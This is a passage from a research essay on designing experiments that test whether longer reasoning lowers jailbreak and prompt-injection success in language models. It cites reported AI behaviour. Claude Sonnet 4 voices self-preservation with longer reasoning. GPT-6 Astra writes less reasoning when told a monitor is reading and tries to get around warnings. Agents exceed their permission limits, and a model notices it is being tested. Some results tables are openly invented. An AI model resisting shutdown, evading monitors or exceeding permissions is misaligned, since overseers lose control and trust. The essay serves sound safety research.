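The requests set upper limits, so using 735 tokens complies with a limit of 1,024. But when the requested budget quadrupled, Qwen3-8B's traces became only 1.7 times as long. Plotting attack success against the requested budget would treat an actual difference of 302 tokens as 768, underestimating the effect of each token by a factor of about 2.5. Experimenters should therefore report the number of tokens used. The request is also an extra instruction, which may change how the model approaches the task.

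Effort settings and reasoning switches can also change the prompt. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of models that handle images, video and text, compared switching reasoning off with leaving it on but supplying an empty trace. Leaving it on adds a line that sets the effort to Qwen3.8-27B's prompt, and a flag to the prompts of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma. These models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with the empty trace than with reasoning switched off. Neither condition has any reasoning tokens, so length can't explain the difference.

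#### Caps and cuts

A token cap can lower attack success just by preventing the model from answering. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B's whole output to 256 tokens with reasoning on, the model used all 256 on its trace and wrote no answer. On harmful requests, a grader that reads only answers would count every such response as safe. The cap should therefore apply only to the trace, with separate room for the answer, and the experimenter should report how many responses hit the limit.

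Even then, the comparison may change two things at once. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), one condition ended the reasoning after 512 tokens and allowed 2,012 tokens in total, while the other allowed 512 in total. Far more responses reached a usable answer in the first condition, but the paper acknowledges that this is evidence only for the effect of both changes together, not of forced termination alone.

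Generating one long trace and cutting it at several points gives a cleaner comparison. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of small models bidding in auctions, forced traces of 0 to 768 tokens and always took the most probable next token. Each short trace was therefore the beginning of the longer ones, so random differences between traces couldn't affect the comparison. The program blocked the token that ends the whole output but not the marker that ends the reasoning, so a model could stop reasoning early and fill the remaining tokens with something else. The study uses forcing as a measurement method and reports unforced runs separately because they are closer to what users get.

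An experiment that compares only two reasoning lengths may miss a change in the direction of the effect. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning changes a model's reading of ordinary sentences in *Entertain, then Cancel*. Someone who hears "some boys play" usually infers that not all of them do. Qwen3-8B chose this reading 35.8% of the time with an empty trace, 52.0% of the time after 128 tokens of reasoning and 1.1% of the time at the end of its trace. Comparing 0 tokens with 128 would suggest that reasoning makes the model more likely to make this inference, while comparing 128 tokens with the full trace would suggest the opposite.

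#### Forced continuation

Making a model continue after it has finished is harder to justify than cutting a trace short. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) tested budget forcing on distilled R1 models by adding "Wait" up to 20 times per trace. As the number of continuations increased, the smallest model's average trace on AIME 2024 grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and its accuracy steadily fell.

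| Distilled R1 model | Accuracy with normal reasoning | Accuracy with forced continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 24.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | 54.4% | 50.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | 68.9% | 70.2% |

In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered 113 to a geometry problem. It gave the same answer after the first two continuations. After the third, it reconsidered steps it had already settled and answered 15. Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that the extra tokens often "overwrite useful partial work". The largest model was mostly unaffected, so this may be a weakness of smaller models.

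The same could happen to a refusal. After a model has decided not to help, an added "Wait" could lead it to look for a mistake and reconsider. Attack success would then rise with length, and the trace might even contain an excuse for complying, but the added "Wait" would have caused the search for one. Ri and colleagues found that forcing traces to be longer made little difference to refusals, so this doesn't always happen. Still, a rise in attack success that appears only with forced continuation is weak evidence for trace drift or loophole search.

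#### Filler

Filler tokens can themselves raise or lower a model's refusal rate, depending on the model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section.

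That is hundreds of times more padding than the 900 tokens in the earlier example, and it was in the prompt rather than a reasoning trace. But the study shows why a filler experiment needs harmless tasks too. The same padding cut GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks from 80% to 40%, so some of its extra refusals may have been a response to confusing input rather than to harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered them. The type of filler also matters, because coherent but irrelevant text reduced this model's performance less than random tokens did.

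### A precedent for supplying one sentence

Kou and colleagues also ran a small experiment, unrelated to safety, that comes close to the design needed for a stated intent. They began each trace with one of three sentences, all 26 tokens long. The first was about what the speaker intended to convey, the second called for careful step-by-step reasoning, and the third called for checking what the words strictly imply. The table shows how often each model then took "some" to mean "not all".

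| Opening of the trace | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Speaker's intention | 12.8% | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| Careful reasoning | 2.6% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Strict meaning | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.1% |

The sentence about intention had the largest effect in all three models. Because the sentences were equally long, added computation can't explain the difference. But for Qwen3-8B, the gap between the first and third sentences is smaller than the variation between runs, so only the other two models give clear support. Without the control sentences, the whole change in Qwen3.5-9B might also have been credited to the mention of intention, but a neutral sentence produced about a quarter of it.

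A safety experiment could use the same structure with refusal as the outcome. It should test several wordings of each sentence, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that nearly identical openings could produce opposite outcomes.

Whether longer reasoning helps a model infer a user's purpose is a separate question. Kou and colleagues found that reasoning helped with inferences that depend on context, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy at interpreting indirect answers to yes-or-no questions by 17.5 points. Their results on "some" might suggest that reasoning doesn't help a model infer purpose, but working out why someone wants a scene about a locksmith probably has more in common with interpreting indirect answers.

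### A combined design

The filler and stated-intent tests work best as one experiment, with the same disguised requests in every condition. All the results in this example are invented. Suppose attacks succeed:

- 40% of the time after 100 tokens of reasoning,
- 20% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning,
- 38% after 100 tokens of reasoning and 900 tokens of filler,
- 22% after 100 tokens of reasoning and a sentence stating the request's purpose.

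Longer reasoning lowers attack success by 20 points. Filler produces a tenth of that drop (2 points), and the stated intent produces nine-tenths (18 points). The simplest reading is that the long trace helps because the model states the purpose somewhere in it, and that computation by itself contributes little. If the filler and stated-intent results were swapped, the compute and stability accounts would be the best candidates. If filler had raised attack success to 55%, trace drift would be the best candidate.

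The two shares don't have to add up to exactly 20 points, as they do here. Stating the purpose might achieve 18 points and filler 12, if either alone makes the model refuse many of the same requests. Testing the sentence and the filler together would show how much their effects overlap.

The small effect of filler could also be the net result of two larger, opposing effects. Suppose the same filler placed *before* the request raises attack success from 40% to 48%. This would suggest that unfamiliar text raises the rate by 8 points, so the computation allowed by filler after the request would have to lower it by about 10 points to bring it down to 38%. Computation would then account for half of the original fall. This estimate is rough because the harm from filler may depend on its position.

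The stated-intent condition shows that supplying the sentence is enough to produce most of the fall in attack success. The removal half of the remove-and-supply test is still needed to show that the long trace works the same way. If the model needs the statements of purpose in its long trace, removing them should return attack success to nearly 40%.

#### If over-refusal jumps

The attribution also assumes that the model became better at recognising harmful requests, but attack success can't show this. The next table adds two possible sets of results, also invented, for harmless look-alikes. For these prompts, the stated intent is the user's actual, harmless purpose.

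| Condition | Attack success | Over-refusal, first case | d′ | Over-refusal, second case | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 40% | 5% | 1.90 | 5% | 1.90 |
| Long reasoning | 20% | 6% | 2.40 | 15% | 1.88 |
| Short reasoning and filler | 38% | 5% | 1.95 | 5% | 1.95 |
| Short reasoning and stated intent | 22% | 6% | 2.33 | 13% | 1.90 |

In the first case, over-refusal barely changes and d′ rises with both long reasoning and the stated intent. The model has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, as intent inference predicts.

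In the second case, over-refusal triples with long reasoning and d′ stays the same, which means the model is refusing more requests of every kind. The stated intent still reproduces nine-tenths of the fall in attack success, but by making the model more cautious even when the stated purpose is harmless. If over-refusal reached 20% after long reasoning, the result would be even worse, because d′ would fall to about 1.7.

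A general warning of the same length would help confirm this, if it also lowered attack success to about 22%.

### How many prompts the experiments need

For a comparison between two attack success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

This gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. By this formula, telling 30% from 20% requires 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 prompts per condition.

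The closed-gap test needs more responses because it compares the effect of length under two rules. The result is an *interaction*, meaning a difference between two differences. It has four cells instead of two, and each adds its own random variation. Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about 580 prompts in each cell, or about 2,320 responses in total, compared with 580 for the simple comparison.

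The most informative comparison in the combined design is between 38% with filler and 22% with a stated intent. It also needs the fewest prompts, about 125 per condition. Detecting any effect of filler takes far more, about 9,300 per condition, because it means telling 40% from 38%. With 290 prompts per condition, the 95% interval around that 2-point fall would run from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 6. An experimenter who found no significant effect of filler at that sample size couldn't rule out that computation explained half of the benefit of longer reasoning.

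The experiment should include about as many harmless prompts as attacks. Distinguishing an over-refusal rate of 6% from one of 13%, the two possibilities for the stated intent in the example, takes about 270 harmless look-alikes per condition. An experiment with 300 attacks and 50 harmless prompts probably could not tell recognition from caution.

Using the same prompts in every condition can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose longer reasoning changes the model's response from compliance to refusal on 12% of prompts and from refusal to compliance on 2%, for a net change of 10 points. A paired test, which uses only the prompts whose outcome changed, would need about 110 prompts instead of 290.

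Sampling each prompt many times is less useful than it appears. Aghajohari and colleagues give the variance of an average score as approximately

*p*(1 − *p*) / (*Qk*),

where *Q* is the number of problems and *k* is the number of answers to each. On this formula, 29 prompts sampled ten times are as good as 290 prompts sampled once. That is reasonable for estimating a model's score on a fixed set of problems, which is their purpose. It doesn't hold for conclusions about disguised requests in general, because a model often responds to the same prompt in the same way every time. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt were 0.8, those 290 answers would be worth only about 35 independent ones. Repeated sampling is still useful for finding borderline prompts, but the experimenter should then measure the results on fresh runs. Otherwise, prompts chosen because attacks happened to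 succeed with short reasoning will look safer in every other condition.

StrongReject's 313 requests are therefore just enough to tell a 30% rate from a 20% rate in one unpaired comparison, and too few for an unpaired test of an interaction. The 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts that Ri and colleagues used are a better starting point, even if most turn out not to be borderline for a given model.

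## What can be tested on closed models, and what has been reported

Outsiders can run only part of the combined design on a closed model, because they can change the prompt but only the developer can edit the reasoning trace. This matters because some of the clearest gains from longer reasoning come from closed models, beginning with the o1 models that Zaremba and colleagues tested.

### What outsiders can change

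Most developers of closed models let users influence how much the model reasons. Anthropic describes effort as the main control over the balance between intelligence, speed and cost in Claude Fable 5. Google's model card *Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025) describes a switch for turning reasoning off and a budget for limiting it. In some of the strongest recent models, reasoning can't be switched off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on its pre-release tests, says users don't have that option. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions no current plans to offer it.

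| Action | Outsiders | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Change the effort setting | Yes | Yes |
| Turn reasoning off | On some models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 | Yes |
| Add filler, a rule or a stated purpose to the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Count the reasoning tokens | Yes, if the developer reports the number | Yes |
| Read the trace | Usually only a summary | Yes |
| Cut, edit or resample the trace | No | Yes |
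| Read the model's activations | No | Yes |
| Retrain the model | Sometimes, through a fine-tuning service | Yes |

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model that doesn't write a reasoning trace. Fine-tuning a model with a hidden trace would be less informative, because outsiders couldn't see what it had learned to write in the trace.

The effort setting can be a poor guide to reasoning length, because the prompt can also change it. In one test, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. The model then wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks at the highest effort settings had no reasoning tokens. This variation is another reason to report token counts.

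Token counts would also help catch mislabelled runs. Gray Swan found that its earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had used reasoning, because a new default turned it on unless the tester turned it off. Anthropic published corrected figures in September 2026.

Outside testers may not be testing the model they chose, because safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time overall, but none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

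### Why a summary can't replace the trace

Suppose a model reasons about the locksmith story, and the user sees only the summary "Considered the user's intent". The trace might contain "they want to break in" (which would support intent inference), "they're probably a novelist" (loophole search) or just "be careful about intent here" (general caution). The summary fits all three, and an experimenter can't test whether a sentence affects the answer by deleting it from the summary, because the model answers from the trace.

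The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that up to 80% of summaries were missing when GPT-6 Astra worked on long simulated cyber tasks. AISI could mostly understand the model's raw reasoning, but the style was compressed and some phrases were unclear, an ambiguity that a fluent summary could hide.

Even a full trace may leave out much of the model's work. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can solve 30.9-minute maths problems half the time and GPT-5.6 Sol can do the same for 3.6-minute problems, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do this might also infer a user's purpose without writing it down.

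### Sorting the experiments

The table groups the main experiments by who can run them on a closed reasoning model. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published results for the middle group.

| Group | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Published | Raising effort on adversarial prompts; turning reasoning off in prompt-injection tests; closing a gap in a policy without varying reasoning length |
| Possible from outside, but no published result found | Adding filler before or after a harmful request; stating the request's purpose in the prompt at low and high effort; comparing open and closed rules at low and high effort; comparing paired requests that differ in a detail about purpose at low and high effort |
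| Possible only for the developer | Removing or supplying a sentence in the trace; putting filler inside the trace; copying the request after the trace; resampling from points within the trace; grading the full trace separately from the answer; safety training on traces of different lengths |

Filler belongs in the middle group because researchers have already added it to closed models' prompts and measured accuracy. Hadeliya and colleagues ran the closest test of refusals, but they used far more padding than a test of extra computation would need.

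An outsider could run the filler test on a closed model by turning reasoning off and using a few hundred tokens of counting as filler. They could keep the two main controls, which are placing the filler before the request and testing harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

#### Filler that the model writes itself

A model might also fill its own trace with irrelevant text. In a test of how well models can control their reasoning, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and told the models to think about anything else. GPT-6 Astra's trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and its answer was correct. GPT-6 Sol's trace discussed the question anyway. (Astra may simply have remembered the answer, so this example doesn't show that it computed anything while writing about the mug.)

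Brauer and colleagues found that filler a model writes itself can improve its accuracy. They showed worked examples to Kimi K2.5, an open reasoning model, and told it not to reason in words. In the 71% of attempts where it wrote the filler as intended, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

The same instruction could accompany harmful requests. Outsiders could measure how often the model refuses, but only OpenAI could check whether it had kept its trace off the subject. OpenAI already measures how well models follow such instructions. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. The experiment would also need harmless requests, because an instruction to hide one's reasoning may itself look suspicious.

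#### A stated purpose at two effort levels

Outsiders can put the purpose in the prompt, since they can't add a sentence to the trace, and check whether extra reasoning effort still helps. In an invented example, attacks succeed 40% of the time at low effort and 20% at high effort. Putting the purpose in the prompt lowers the low-effort rate to 22%. If high effort then lowers the rate only to 21%, most of its original benefit probably came from working out the purpose. If it lowers the rate to 11%, halving it as before, the extra reasoning must help in some other way.

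This test is weaker than editing the trace, because a model may trust a statement in its prompt more than its own guess. It also needs a general warning as a control. On Anthropic's harmful test requests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response 5.3% of the time without a system prompt and 0.5% with the one used on claude.ai. That prompt includes safety instructions but can't include the purpose of each request. Over-refusal rose only from zero to 0.34%.

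A similar test could compare a rule that has a gap with one that doesn't. Anthropic describes a request much like the one for the locksmith story. A user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards) helped with the scene but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story. An outsider could test whether a model distinguishes the scene from the script more often at high effort, and whether it still needs the extra effort when a rule explicitly covers fiction.

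#### Choosing a model with room to improve

The strongest models now fail so rarely on standard tests that there is little room for more reasoning effort to improve them. Distinguishing a 5% attack success rate from a 2.5% one takes about 900 prompts per condition, by the formula for sample size. GPT-6 Luna may be a better model to test than GPT-6 Astra because attacks on it succeed more often. On OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, 11% to 27% of attacks succeeded against Luna, depending on the subject, compared with 2% to 9% against Astra. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's resistance may come from a general tendency to refuse, so tests on Luna also need to measure over-refusal.

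### Self-preservation in Claude Sonnet 4

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Anthropic Fellows Program, July 2025) includes one of the few published results on reasoning length and a safety-related behaviour in a closed model. Most of the study concerns accuracy. For example, the researchers told each model that it had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant 61% probability about the fruits' varieties, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as they reasoned longer, because they kept trying to use the probability.

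The study compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In the *controlled* set-up, the researchers asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the *natural* set-up, they let the model choose how much to reason and compared its shorter and longer traces. The controlled set-up is better for finding causes, because difficult questions can distort the natural comparison.

On questions about survival instinct, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning increased. Without reasoning, the model tended to dismiss the question by denying any sense of self-preservation. With a large reasoning budget, it often said it preferred to continue existing, and in one response it described "a deep reluctance" about losing the ability to help people.

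This result shows a change in the model's descriptions of itself, which may not predict its behavior if someone tried to shut it down. Most of the other models were stable across reasoning lengths on the safety tasks, so the result may depend on how Anthropic trained this model.

The result also doesn't separate length from content, because the longer responses contained more elaborate self-reflection, which might have produced the preference. The stability account could also explain the fall. Only Anthropic could run the test that separates the two, because it requires replacing part of Claude's trace with an unrelated discussion.

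### Prompt injection with reasoning on and off

Anthropic's September 2026 card splits some prompt-injection results by whether the model reasoned. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The table shows how attack success changed when reasoning was turned on, without Anthropic's extra prompt-injection detectors.

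| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 3.61% → 2.68% | 0.15% → 0.30% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 84.94% → 90.93% | 40.30% → 19.47% |
| Computer use | 3.57% → 0.18% | 4.86% → 2.25% |

Attacks succeeded less often with reasoning in four of the six comparisons and more often in two. The largest difference was for Sonnet 5 against the stronger attacker, where reasoning halved the success rate. With the detectors on, reasoning more than halved it, from 37.51% to 15.76%.

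The other differences are less certain. Opus 5's coding results include answers from Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 57% of the requests in the earlier attacker's test. If that share was different with reasoning on, the change in attack success may have little to do with reasoning. On computer use, Opus 5's 3.57% rate without reasoning represents 100 successful attempts, all from four of the 14 scenarios. The five successes with reasoning all came from one scenario. Attempts in the same scenario tend to have similar results, so the comparison is closer to four scenarios against one than to 100 successes against five.

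Sonnet 5's results with the detectors on show that the small differences are unreliable. With reasoning off, the earlier coding attacker's success rate was 0.20% with detectors and 0.15% without them. Detectors shouldn't help an attacker, so a difference of that size is probably noise. With the detectors on, the effect of reasoning also reversed in this test and on computer use.

These tests don't cover harmful requests from the user. Anthropic tests responses to such requests with reasoning on and off when users can choose either mode, but publishes only the combined rate. For instance, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious computer-use tasks on average. It might have refused 93.75% in both modes, or 100% in one and 87.5% in the other.

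### Results by reasoning budget at OpenAI

The text on jailbreaks and prompt injection in OpenAI's card, last updated on September 29, 2026, gives no results by reasoning effort. The card does compare reasoning budgets in a few tests of GPT-6 Astra as a long-running agent. In one, the user's permissions or the task's scope changed partway through. The agent responded properly in 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%) without an explicit reasoning budget, and in 92.2% to 93.3% with one. The rate showed no clear trend as the budget grew, but with so few episodes the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

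In another test, the agent worked through a chain of tasks with different limits on what it could do. It exceeded those limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. An explicit reasoning budget made little difference on the shorter chain but improved results on the longer one. Reasoning may therefore help a model keep track of its permissions when there is more to remember, though the test didn't examine what the model wrote.

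OpenAI also varied how much simulated time the agent had, from four minutes to a year. The share of runs in which Astra tried to get around a warning stayed between 15.0% and 17.2%, compared with 17.4% at the maximum reasoning budget. But a time budget doesn't determine reasoning length, because the agent had a clock and could wait. It used little of the simulated year.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included remarks that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Part of the rise may reflect longer traces, which have more room for such remarks. But if more reasoning helps a model recognise tests, any comparison of effort levels becomes harder to interpret, because attack success could fall with effort in an experiment and not in ordinary use. Outsiders who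 see only the model's answers can't check whether this is happening.

Neither card separates the length of the reasoning from its content in tests of refusals or attacks. Searches up to early December 2026 found no system cards for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the newest models may have results that would change this conclusion.

### What developers could release without showing the traces

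When OpenAI introduced o1-preview in September 2024, its reasons for hiding the raw traces included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring them for misbehaviour. Monitoring works best if the company doesn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and OpenAI didn't want to show users traces without that training. A company can withhold the text for these reasons and still publish numbers about it.

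The easiest results for developers to release are those they already have. Anthropic could publish its refusal rates separately for reasoning on and off. OpenAI already plots how models' control over their reasoning varies with trace length, and could plot refusals and over-refusals the same way.

Resampling would be more informative, and OpenAI has published aggregate results from a similar method. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had two models write a new last turn. An automated monitor then checked the reasoning and actions for serious misbehaviour. It flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI could publish these totals without releasing the underlying traces.

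For a remove-and-supply experiment, a developer could publish the refusal rates with and without the sentence about purpose, the rates for harmless look-alikes, the number of reasoning tokens, and the share of traces in which the sentence appeared. It wouldn't have to publish the sentence itself, which might help attackers.

Readers would have to trust the developer's labels, since deciding whether a sentence states a purpose or makes an excuse takes judgement. Outside evaluators could check a sample under a confidentiality agreement. Apollo had access to Astra's visible reasoning for two days, but had no such access for GPT-5.6 Sol and had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison. Evaluators would need more than two days to check a remove-and-supply experiment if they also had to label the traces, but much less time if the developer had already run it and they only had to relabel a random sample.
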